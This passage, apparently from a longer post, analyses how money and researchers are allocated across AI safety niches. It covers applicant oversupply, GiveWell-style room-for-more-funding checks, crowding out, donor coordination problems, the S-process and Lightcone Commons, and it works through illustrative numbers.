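If each failed attempt costs the world $18,000 in lost donations, the figure in a later version of the post, the field does best with about 280 applicants. But if people weigh that $18,000 against all the good they would do in the job, they keep applying until there are about 1,150. Like the researchers who crowd onto one problem in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each applicant mistakenly credits herself with results that someone else would have achieved.

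Even if Alice allows for this, she may still apply when doing so makes the field worse off, because her private costs differ from the social ones. In the later version's example, one more attempt costs her only about $690, since she can apply for many jobs during the same six months, but the field loses whenever another applicant adds less than $18,000. In one case the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but people have a reason to keep entering until there are more than 178,000. Those figures are far larger than the real field and only illustrate how wide the gap can become.

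The result depends heavily on how much better the best candidates are than the rest. With the exponential distribution, quadrupling the number of applicants cuts the value of the next one to a quarter. If a few people are vastly better than everyone else, the value falls more slowly. In one such distribution it only halves, so a large and wasteful contest might be worth holding to find them. Nobody has published the data on candidates' quality and success rates that would show which case is closer to the truth.

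The model also assumes, not quite correctly, that employers can identify the best people and that the number of posts is fixed. Interviewees reported that some employers spend as little as 30 seconds on a CV, which makes a larger pool of applicants less useful. But people who start organisations create posts, and new money can too. Another forum calculation values one additional early-career researcher as highly as a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities, though the result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If that is right and a new applicant has even a 1% chance of adding one researcher to the field, she is worth more than the $18,000.

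Applying for a few jobs or a career transition grant before resigning takes little effort and gives Alice some idea of her chances. By November BlueDot had made 95 of these grants, averaging about $59,000. A grant covers part of what the move would cost Alice, which will encourage more people to try. The grants help the field only if the funder is good at picking people who will find useful work that others wouldn't have done as well.

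### Too many juniors and too few seniors

The model fits jobs with many strong applicants. But if a search for a head of operations has failed for months, there is no runner-up to displace, and whoever takes the job adds nearly its full value. A niche can therefore have plenty of one kind of worker and be badly short of another.

Suppose each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, and unsupervised juniors get little done. A niche with 100 senior researchers and 600 juniors can then use only 400 of the juniors well. Hiring another junior would add almost nothing, while hiring another senior researcher would add her own work and make four more juniors productive. This shortage of senior researchers isn't visible in the total headcount of 700 or in the long list of applicants for junior posts.

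The shortage of supervisors could end if the 200 juniors without one stayed long enough to become senior, but without supervision or jobs, many will probably leave first. Paying for 100 more fellowships would leave 300 juniors without a supervisor, while helping 50 experienced researchers move into the niche instead would give all 600 juniors one.

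## Checking how much more money a niche can use

A donor who pays for more fellowships in a niche that lacks supervisors will get little for the money. Donors can avoid this by asking, before they give, what the extra money would buy. GiveWell has struggled with this question since it began. It calls the answer a charity's room for more funding, meaning the additional amount the charity could use productively, given what others will give it. The forum entry *Room for more funding* also applies the idea to whole focus areas, and warns that past results are a poor guide when returns are diminishing.

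### What GiveWell asks a charity

A good programme may lack something other than money. GiveWell argued, for example, that the surgery charity Smile Train was short of skilled surgeons. Donors can't solve this by earmarking their gifts, because a charity that doesn't want to expand a programme can spend the earmarked money on it and use the money it would otherwise have spent there for something else.

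*Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* describes GiveWell's first checks, which relied heavily on a charity's accounts. Growing expenses suggested that the charity could expand further, and very large reserves suggested that it couldn't spend what it already had. GiveWell also asked charities what they would do with a large increase in funding, but the answers didn't help much. Charities tried to say what GiveWell wanted to hear, though they often misjudged what that was, and hardly any said they had enough money. From late 2009 GiveWell asked instead how a charity's activities would change at several levels of total funding, so that it could later compare the plan with what happened.

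By 2015, GiveWell had begun ranking separate funding gaps as well as whole charities, because a charity's first million dollars can do far more than its twentieth (*Our updated top charities for giving season 2015*, 2015). It gave priority to "capacity-relevant" money, which helps a charity develop, for instance by entering a new country. "Execution" money pays for more of the same programme and comes in three levels. A charity that receives less than its Level 1 amount will more likely than not have to limit its work for lack of funds. The Level 2 amount gives it about an 80% chance of avoiding that, and the Level 3 amount about 95%, so the money added at each level is less likely to be needed.

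To estimate how much more money the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bednets, could use, GiveWell began with $70.4 million of deals under negotiation. It subtracted the $18.5 million AMF already held and the $1.6 million expected from donors GiveWell did not influence, which left a gap of $50.3 million. GiveWell then ranked the gaps of all four top charities and advised the foundation Good Ventures to fill them from the top until its $44.4 million ran out.

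| Priority | Charity | Type of gap | Size of gap | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | Capacity-relevant | $7.6m | $7.6m |
| 1 | AMF | Capacity-relevant | $6.5m | $6.5m |
| 1 | GiveDirectly and SCI | Reward for being a top charity | $1m each | $1m each |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | Capacity-relevant | $8.8m | $8.8m |
| 2 | Deworm the World | Execution, Level 2 | $3.2m | $3.2m |
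| 2 | AMF | Execution, Level 1 | $43.8m | $16.3m |
| 3 | SCI | Execution, Level 1 | $4.9m | nothing |
| 3 | AMF | Execution, Level 2 | $24.0m | nothing |

GiveWell rated AMF and Deworm the World equally before considering room for more funding. But the recommended grants would fill Deworm the World's most useful funding gaps and leave AMF $27.5 million short of Level 1. GiveWell expected other donors to give only about $15 million over the following few months, so it recommended that they give to AMF and moved Deworm the World down to third.

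Two years earlier, AMF had been unable to spend most of the $10.6 million that donors had given it on GiveWell's advice, even though there weren't enough nets for everyone at risk of malaria (GiveWell, *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*, 2013). AMF held enough money for about four million nets, but its largest distribution so far had been 270,000. It now had to negotiate with national governments, which could choose bigger funders that asked for less reporting. GiveWell thought that a few million dollars more would make this harder, because AMF would have to find even more distributions, whereas $30–40 million might make it easier by letting AMF supply a whole country.

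The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) said it could distribute every net it could afford if it were willing to tolerate theft. *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) explains why a second evaluator, Giving What We Can, kept AMF on its list. AMF committed most of its funds in 2014, and by late 2015 GiveWell put AMF's total funding gap at $98.2 million.

Room also depends on how cost-effective a use of money must be to count. GiveWell (2021) defines room as the sum of the opportunities that meet its bar for cost-effectiveness. Suppose it finds $10 million of malaria grants that do eight times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, and $20 million of cash grants. If the bar is eight times cash, there is room for $10 million, and lowering it to cash itself raises that to $30 million. In 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar for its global health work, which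 creates room even if the charities haven't changed.

Forecasts of how much more money a niche can use may go out of date quickly. In late 2021, GiveWell expected to have more money than it could spend well until 2023. By July 2022, it expected to have less than it could spend well (GiveWell, 2022).

### Allowing for what other donors will do

If another donor would have paid for a project anyway, a gift to it just frees that donor's money for something else. Economists call this crowding out, and donors often call it funging. Let v be the good a dollar does in the project, w the good it does in whatever the other donor would fund instead, and p the chance that the other donor would have paid. A dollar given to the project then does

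(1 − p)·v + p·w

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives figures for a programme that protects children with malaria medicine. It puts the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It also estimates that money the Global Fund spends elsewhere does about 14% as much good as the programme. With v = 1 and w = 0.14, a dollar is worth about 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. So the same work is nearly twice as good a purchase in Sokoto for this reason alone. (GiveWell's full estimates, which reflect other differences too, are about 30 times cash and 11 times cash.)

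A reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, and a GiveWell staff member replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally tested its guesses by looking back at programmes it declined to fund. *Revisiting leverage* (2018) mentions, for instance, that other funders paid for some of the net distributions that AMF had considered but not funded. AI risk funders could do the same with the applications they reject.

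Crowding out, where one donor's grant leads another donor to fund something else, probably wastes less in AI risk than in malaria, because the main AI risk funders have similar aims. If the second donor's next project is as good as the first donor's best alternative, crowding out shrinks the advantage of a good grant but can't make it worse than giving elsewhere. A grant can also attract money. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a drug company donates medicine only after someone has paid for the programme that will use it.

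### Five steps for a niche

GiveWell designed these methods for charities. Applied to a niche, they come to roughly this:

1. List the money the niche already has, including grants that funders have promised but not yet paid.
2. Ask what the next $1 million would buy, then what $5 million would buy, then $20 million.
3. Find out whether money or people would run out first at each of those sizes.
4. Estimate what others will give if this donor gives nothing.
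5. Compare the last part of the money with the best use for it elsewhere.

Even the first step is difficult. *Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's public database, which covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants. It includes labelled estimates of money that funders don't report. But a list of past grants doesn't show how long an organisation's money will last. Funders' own databases also have gaps. As of November 2026, Manifund could not find Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, in that funder's public records.

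The table shows figures for an invented niche. In this example, each dollar does 1 unit of good if the donor gives it to their best alternative or if other donors move it elsewhere.

| Money | What it would buy | Good per dollar | Chance that others would pay | Good per dollar, allowing for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1m | Renewals for researchers whose grants are ending | 4 | 80% | 1.6 |
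| Next $4m | Bigger teams at existing organisations | 2 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Next $15m | New organisations that don't yet have leaders | 0.7 | 10% | 0.73 |

The donor should stop at $5 million, because the last $15 million does less good per dollar than the alternative. This holds even though the whole $20 million averages about 1.1 units of good per dollar before accounting for other donors, which looks slightly better than the alternative. Someone with only $1 million should, if anything, put it into the bigger teams, because other donors will probably pay for the renewals.

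### Forethought's two budgets

The fundraiser that Forethought ran in late 2025 gives enough detail to try most of these steps on one organisation.

| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1m | $5.1m |
| Full-time staff | 12.93 | 16.02 |
| Further money needed to reach June 2027 | $2.4m | $3.9m |

Forethought already had enough money to run the baseline plan until mid-December 2026. The $2.4 million would therefore have kept that plan going for about six more months, without paying for any extra work in 2026. The other $1.5 million, about $1 million of it for 2026, was for growth and would have paid for roughly three more people and their projects. Each added position would have cost about $320,000 a year, much the same as the existing ones.

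Money seems to have been the tighter limit. Forethought was in the middle of a hiring round, liked its applicants, and expected to hire at least three researchers, possibly more if it could afford them. Forethought, the recipient, is the only source for this, but a specific claim about one hiring round is more useful than a general statement of need.

Forethought's head wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that Coefficient Giving still recommended the organisation, but Good Ventures had decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences. The private donors Forethought relied on were not giving enough to fill the funding gap easily. Nanda, a regranter on Manifund, asked grantmakers whether large donors were likely to fill it, concluded that they weren't, and gave Forethought money. He still said, in his comment on Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a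 world with superintelligent AI systems*, that his gift would mostly extend its runway and make rapid growth more comfortable, and he didn't consider it "critical or deeply counterfactual". Forethought reported on the same page that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, so another year like that would have closed the gap.

Forethought thinks its work doesn't lend itself easily to numerical estimates of impact, so although a donor can work out what the money would buy, they have to judge independently whether three more researchers there would do more good than three elsewhere.

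Forethought's budgets also don't show how much more money any one niche could use, because it studies AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance, among other things. An appeal from Rethink Priorities has the same limitation. The organization set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and said it could use at least $9.3 million, but the extra $1.8 million would be spread over global health, animal welfare, AI and surveys.

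In June 2026, Forethought's *Donate* page still directed readers to the same 2026 budget. Anyone relying on it in December would be using a year-old estimate of a gap that may have closed. Gaps can close quickly, as happened at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which switched from research to communications and policy in 2024. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December fundraiser raised $3.4 million towards a target of $6 million. In January a donor offered another $2.9 million to complete it, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Within a few months, MIRI went from 57% of its target to more than two and a half times its target.

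### Why a niche is harder to check

A niche's funding needs are harder to assess than a charity's, because a niche has no budget or director to consult and people can found new organisations in it when they hear that money is available. The $160 million grant missing from the public records went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. Someone who had added up the funding gaps of existing organisations a year earlier would have missed it.

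Funders also encourage existing organisations to grow. Coefficient Giving urges its strongest grantees to bring it bigger plans, and recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double its support over the previous four years. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a similar experience at Coefficient Giving, whose careers team expected to award about $5 million to organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The team received 474 applications and awarded about $13 million, which it attributes to both the number and the quality of the applications. Asking how much money a niche can use may therefore give a funder a much lower figure than offering to pay for the work.

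Other errors make a niche seem able to use more money than it can. An interpretability group could apply to a digital minds fund with a project it was going to do anyway, then spend the project's original budget on something else. The digital minds niche would appear to have absorbed another grant, although nobody had done any more work on digital minds. Organisations' funding gaps can also overlap. If five organisations each want to hire three senior researchers, their gaps add up to fifteen salaries, but the niche can use only six if just six suitable people are looking for such jobs.

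Recipients also have an obvious reason to report a funding gap, and donors can't easily tell why a respected organisation has one. In a reply to a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its writer gives several possible explanations. The organisation may want donors other than Coefficient Giving. It may have found new uses for money only recently, and Coefficient Giving can't investigate such claims from every grantee every few months. Its renewal may be waiting in a queue. Or Coefficient Giving may have just approved a very large grant that outsiders haven't heard about. A donor should respond differently to each explanation, and the organisation could usually say which applies.

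### Counting people instead of money

Someone choosing a career can use the same five steps, counting people instead of dollars. The first step is to count who already works in the niche and who is training for it, separately for juniors and seniors. The next is to ask what another five, twenty or a hundred people would do and who would supervise them. At each size, a shortage of money for salaries, supervisors or suitable applicants might limit growth.

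Employers have most of this information. The same Coefficient Giving staff member writes that the organisation can hire only so many early-career grantmakers before it needs more experienced managers. It also regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than it planned, and when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the result is often "just one fewer grantmaker". In the crowding-out formula, p is close to zero for a strong candidate there, because nobody else would have taken the job.

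Other employers could publish comparable figures after each hiring round, such as how many people they meant to hire, how many they hired, and how many rejected applicants they would have hired with more money or more managers. The niche needs more applicants of that kind if the last number is zero and posts are still empty, but not if the number is large. A list of vacancies alone doesn't show which is the case.

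### Public profiles of who needs money

Every new donor now has to collect much of this information from scratch, often by emailing organisations one at a time. The grantmaking.ai project, which Manifund hosts, is trying to put it in one place. It uses public sources to build a public profile for each AI safety organisation, project or independent researcher. Those profiled can then take over their profiles and add how long their money will last, how much they are trying to raise, and which other funders they have applied to. Experienced reviewers can publish their favourite projects and their reasons for choosing them.

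Information about pending applications could be the most useful part of the profiles, because a list of past grants omits grants that other funders are about to make. But recipients have to update the profiles themselves, and an organisation that has just filled its funding gap has little reason to do so quickly.

The project tested its system with a $1 million grant round that closed in July 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects. If those included all 33 funded projects, the other 58 would have needed roughly another $1.8 million at the average grant size. Few estimates of how much more money a niche can use are based on actual proposals, but this one covers only small projects and depends on those reviewers' standards. The organisers had hoped to give out about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but they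 had not announced a second round by November.

### Opportunities that Good Ventures leaves to others

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said, without showing its calculation, that it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The advantage comes partly from projects that Good Ventures declines to fund, and partly from grantees that want less than half of their funding from any one source. Each dollar that such a grantee gets from another donor allows Good Ventures to give it about a dollar more. This implicit match ends once the grantee has enough other donors.

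A rough calculation suggests that the advantage might shrink to about 45% of what it was between 2025 and 2026. It assumes that outside donors fund one set of opportunities and Good Ventures another, with logarithmic returns in both. According to Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026, more than five times as much, while Coefficient Giving's total is set to rise about 2.4-fold. The value of an extra dollar therefore falls in both sets, but more in the outside one. A grant that was twice as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant would now be slightly worse, and one that was five times as good would be a little over twice as good. With the gentler curve that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell (η = 0.375), those grants would be about 1.5 and 3.7 times as good.

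The real decline is probably slower. Outside funders support many of the same organisations as Good Ventures, so much of the new money won't go to the projects Good Ventures leaves out. New opportunities also keep appearing. But Coefficient Giving is recruiting donors quickly. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes.

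The estimate of a two-to-five-times advantage also applies to donors who take Coefficient Giving's advice, which it offers to people giving at least $250,000 a year. Its advisers can stop recommending a project once somebody has funded it. A donor who reads the estimate and then gives to a well-known organisation has no reason to expect the same advantage.

### When several donors make the same check

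If ten donors had separately checked Forethought's fundraiser on the same day, each would have found room for the same $3.9 million. If each had given that amount, Forethought would have received $39 million, more than seven years of its expansion budget. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of ten funders and a $9 million gap, and more careful research by each donor would not prevent it.

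Estimating what others will give helps only if each donor counts the other donors who are making the same estimate at that moment, and donors can't identify them from past grants, budgets and public profiles. The donors also can't all safely assume that somebody else will give. GiveWell could avoid this problem in 2015 because it advised both Good Ventures and thousands of smaller donors, and could tell the smaller donors what funding gap would remain after Good Ventures' grants. Donors without a shared adviser have to tell one another what they plan to give, or allocate their grants jointly.

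## Coordinating who funds and who works on what

Donors who can't see one another's plans may all rush into a niche or all hold back. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* explains why donors would rather go last. Every project that somebody else pays for leaves them more money for causes that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to back a company early because early money buys the most equity.

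### When everyone waits for somebody else

Suppose a project needs $2 million, and several donors could each afford it. Each values the project at 6 units. Each also has a favourite cause, where the same $2 million would be worth 2 units to her and nothing to the others. A donor gets 6 if she pays for the project, 8 if someone else pays (6 from the project and 2 from her favourite cause), and only 2 if nobody does. She would pay if she knew that the others wouldn't, but she would rather one of them did.

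Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If n donors decide at the same time and all reason alike, each pays with the probability p that makes paying and waiting equally attractive:

6 = 8 − 6(1 − p)^(n−1)

| Donors | Chance that each pays | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | More than one pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% | 38% | 32% |

The same ten donors could leave the project unfunded or fund it several times over, and each outcome is nearly as likely as funding it exactly once. Adding donors makes it more likely that nobody funds it.

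In 2014, GiveWell publicly discussed a problem that arises when two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell and Good Ventures also worried that if Good Ventures filled every gap GiveWell found, other donors would learn to avoid the causes it liked. They preferred splitting, in which Good Ventures pays a share of the gap and leaves the rest to others. When two donors split a gap evenly, neither has to outwait the other.

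Splitting the funding works only if the other donors give their share. In 2015, GiveWell didn't expect other donors to give enough to bring the Against Malaria Foundation up to its first funding level.

### Free riding on shared priorities

Donors can also neglect a cause that they all value because each values something else more. A forum writer illustrated this with a donor who cares most about AI safety and an environmentalist, each with $1,000. Both value work on climate change, but the first donor values AI safety 50% more, the environmentalist values conservation 50% more, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. If a dollar spent on climate change is worth one unit to each donor, they get 1,500 units each by funding their favourites. They would get 2,000 each if they both funded climate work, but a donor who switched alone would get only 1,000. If a third donor with another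 favourite joined them, cooperating would give each donor 3,000 units, twice as much as they get separately.

According to this argument, following the neglectedness rule means free riding. A donor who follows it leaves climate work to the many others who already fund it, and funds whatever those funders undervalue. The same could happen within AI risk. If every funder thinks monitoring is useful but has a niche it likes better, monitoring could end up with less money than any of them would want.

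Several people replied that the example depends on its numbers. If each donor's favourite is k times as good as the shared cause, n donors with equal budgets gain by cooperating only if n is greater than k. Effective altruists often think their top cause is ten times as good as the next one. One commenter counted about four schools of donors within effective altruism, which would be too few.

The writer answered that the example assumes constant returns. With logarithmic returns, donors who value all the causes but rank them differently can always gain by cooperating, though perhaps not much. Suppose each donor cares ten times as much about her own niche as about the shared one. Two such donors acting separately would each put about 5% of their budget into the shared niche, but both would be better off if each put in 9%. Cooperating would help them about as much as having 2% more money. Ten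 such donors acting separately would put in only 1% each, and cooperating would help them as much as having 13% more money. So the shared niche can be very short of funds even when each donor loses fairly little.

Another reply asked who would return the favour. Cooperation is worthwhile when the other side notices and responds, and it is hard to see how "the climate movement" could decide to help AI safety in exchange. An 80,000 Hours staff member added that the biggest gains probably come from helping future generations, who have nothing to bargain with. The writer conceded that cooperation might not be worth the effort of organising it, and recommended no major change for now.

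The objection about reciprocity is weaker within AI risk, where a few funders provide most of the money and many of them know one another. They also have broadly similar values, which reduces free riding but not the risk that they all fill the same gap.

### How the S-process divides money

The S-process is a procedure that the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed to let several evaluators divide one budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps:

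1. Each evaluator, whom the fund calls a recommender, estimates how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. This gives a curve that usually falls as the grant grows.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much it values letting each one direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates the grants that would follow, and everyone can adjust their figures and run it again.
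5. The funder makes final changes.

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes a simulation in which participants take turns giving to the opportunity they currently value most. Each turn starts from what everyone has already given.

For example, a funder might let evaluators A and B each divide $300,000 among applicants X, Y and Z. The table shows how much good each evaluator expects from an applicant's first, second and third $100,000. Neither expects any good from a fourth.

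| | Applicant X | Applicant Y | Applicant Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 10, 6, 2 | 7, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Evaluator B | 8, 5, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 2 |

If evaluators A and B decide separately, each gives $200,000 to X. A gives its remaining $100,000 to Y, and B gives its remaining $100,000 to Z. X receives $400,000, although both evaluators think the third $100,000 is worth little and the fourth is worth nothing.

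When A and B take turns, A first funds X and B funds Z. A values Y's first $100,000 at 7 and X's second at 6, so it funds Y next. B gives X its second $100,000, then A funds Y again and B funds Z again. Each applicant receives $200,000 in total. The result is worth 27 instead of 26 by A's estimates, and 27 instead of 25 by B's.

Evaluators can still free ride. If B pretended to see almost no value in X, A would pay for both of X's grants and B could give all $300,000 to Z. That outcome is worth 29 by B's true estimates, so B benefits from lying. thezvi, who has been an evaluator for the fund four times, acknowledges that people can game the system to some extent but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. That requires evaluators to know one another's views well enough to notice a strange estimate.

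The fund has also tried a more direct way to discourage other donors from waiting for it to fill funding gaps. In 2025 it let applicants take some of their money as matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in that round. If outside donors wait for the fund to fill the whole gap, part of the money may go unclaimed.

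Donors outside the round can use its results too. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation would allocate an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio would get $780,000 of the $5 million but only $950,000 of the $15 million, so the evaluators thought further grants to it would soon do less good. METR, which tests AI models, would go from $220,000 to $1.21 million. Few funders publish anything this close to a curve of marginal value. Several donors could still fill the same gap, since the fund only asks donors to get in touch if they make a significant contribution.

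### The 2026 round

The 2026 main round recommended 115 grants worth $63.13 million. It was the first to have more than one funder, with Tallinn providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million.

Some evaluators belong to special tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund created these in 2024 for two values, freedom and fairness, and recruited separate evaluators for each (*S-Process Tracks*, 2026). The table combines the fund's 2025 results, the estimates it published before the latest round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), and the 2026 results reported by Manifund.

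| Who recommended the money | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12m | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2–4m | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2–4m | $1.80m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Average of all evaluators | no estimate | $3.58m | no estimate | $10.40m |
| Total | $10–20m | $34.33m | $14–28m | $63.13m |

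The Freedom Track's large total in 2025 probably reflects the funders' choice to rely heavily on its evaluators, rather than a rush into one niche. Those evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the tracks together. Evaluators can consider any eligible application, and they often went outside their own track.

The round also strained its evaluators. The fund expected each of them to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. thezvi spent considerably longer and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down", partly because evaluators had to return to every application several times.

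According to Manifund, the chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, also acknowledged in September that it had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended. It had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later said that its earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto them. Although the S-process can work out who should pay for a grant, it can't settle whether a controversial one should go ahead.

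### Lightcone Commons, pooled funds and regranting

Lightcone Commons opens a similar procedure to any donor who gives at least $100,000 a year. Funders and evaluators list the order in which they would fund projects, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total giving in the round (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose one funder is giving $9 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and would fund it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $90,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller funder pays the other $10,000 plus the remaining $50,000.

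Funders can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit anything. If one changes a budget or an allocation at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their final grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and Habryka says anyone who doesn't will be barred from future rounds. Tallinn made his $10 million for the first round conditional on other people contributing $10 million, which gave them a reason not to wait for him.

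At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, and by November the platform's estimate was about $45 million. Lightcone Commons now aims to hold rounds monthly instead of every three months, which would also reduce herding because funders could take account of the previous round's grants. But the first round and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 giving together amount to about 6% of the AI safety money that Manifund expects this year. Funders on the platform can still duplicate grants made through the other processes that allocate the remaining 94%.

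Pooled funds keep their own donors from all filling the same gap by having one group of managers choose the grants. The Astralis Foundation, for instance, combines money from more than a dozen donors. Separate funds can still fill the same gap, however. Donors usually give to a pool before they know which grants it will make, and other funders often hear about those grants much later. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, had published none of its grants by November. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the old fund is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a larger pool.

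Funders can reveal more by announcing a joint call. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Other funders knew the topic, the amount and the deadline before any grants went out, and could limit their own funding for the topic accordingly.

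Regranting works best when regrantors can see one another's grants. On Manifund, proposals and donations are public, so a regrantor can check how much a project has raised before adding to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each for fast grants. Lightcone Commons can reimburse such grants from its larger rounds. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 straight away, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the regrantor's budget, so the project isn't paid twice.

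| Arrangement | What participants see before money moves | What outsiders see before money moves |
|---|---|---|
| S-process | Other evaluators' views and simulated grants | An estimate of the round's size |
| Lightcone Commons | Applications, most evaluations and how funders would split costs | Little, unless participants publish it |
| Pooled fund | Managers see planned grants, but donors usually don't | Usually nothing |
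| Joint call for proposals | What each partner plans to give | Topic, total budget and deadline |
| Regranting on Manifund | Proposals and earlier gifts | The same |

Privacy explains some of the gaps in the last column. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says evaluators may publish the order in which they would fund projects, but by default only people with a role on the platform can see applications. A list of niches and provisional amounts would give other funders most of what they need without revealing sensitive details about applicants.

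### Spreading researchers across niches

Researchers have nothing like the S-process. They do have public headcounts, but these omit people in training. Training programmes could easily fill that gap by reporting how many people in each new cohort have chosen each niche.

Another approach is to choose by comparative advantage, meaning that people do the work at which they are best relative to others. Suppose there is one post in interpretability and one in control, and two researchers would do the following amounts of good:

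| | Interpretability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

If Ana takes the post that suits her best, Ben works on control and they do 12 units of good in total. If they swap, they do 14. Ana is better at both jobs, but working on control reduces Ben's output much more than hers.

To find her comparative advantage, a researcher would have to know other researchers' skills as well as her own. Employers and training programmes are better placed to make this comparison because they see many candidates. They could tell a strong applicant for a crowded niche that another team needs her more. Structural-genomics groups in biology went further and assigned proteins to their scientists. No AI safety organisation seems to have tried assigning people across niches, and many researchers would resist it, since they do their best work on problems they enjoy.

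Staggered entry would limit how many people can respond to a signal before anyone sees the result. A careers website could recommend a new niche to a tenth of its readers, count how many started training, and then decide whether to recommend it to the next tenth. Fellowships already stagger entry to some extent, because they admit people in cohorts and each mentor can take only a few. But different fellowships don't appear to coordinate their cohorts.

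Randomised entry needs even less information. If 200 people read about a niche with room for 20, each could join with probability one in ten. About 20 would join on average, and between 12 and 28 would join about 95% of the time. If there were really 400 readers, about 40 would join, which is too many but far better than 400. Few people would choose a career at random, but a website could get much of the benefit by showing each reader a different random selection from a long list of promising niches. Nobody in AI risk appears to have tried this. If a niche needs several people at once to get started, the website should instead feature that niche prominently so that people converge on it.

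### Making the same mistake together

The main objection to coordination is that it can replace many independent mistakes with one shared mistake. Suppose every evaluator judges a project correctly 70% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance that a good project gets no money | Chance that a bad project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 30% |
| Five funders deciding separately | 0.2% | 83% |
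| Five funders following one adviser | 30% | 30% |
| One funder taking a majority vote of five independent evaluators | 16% | 16% |

Five independent funders will almost never all reject a good project, but a bad project also has five chances to find a backer. That risk may be acceptable for small research grants, where a bad project wastes some money and a good one might open up a new niche. It is much harder to justify for a political campaign that could backfire. If all five funders follow one adviser, they avoid paying for the same project five times, but they make as many errors of judgement as a single funder.

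The S-process leans towards separate decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process is designed to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone likes. The fund has since added an artificial evaluator that averages everybody's curves. The two approaches favour different projects. In 2025, the research organisation FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the averaging evaluator, so many evaluators must have thought fairly well of it. The research group PIBBSS got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the averaging evaluator, so it might have received very little under a rule that required broad agreement.

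Correlated error matters more when one funder supplies most of the money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. In Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is Good Ventures, accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and 54% of the money expected in 2026. Manifund's list omits some funders and counts some money twice, so the 2025 figure doesn't contradict Todd's estimate. A standard measure of concentration, 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares, gives the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and about 3 expected in 2026.

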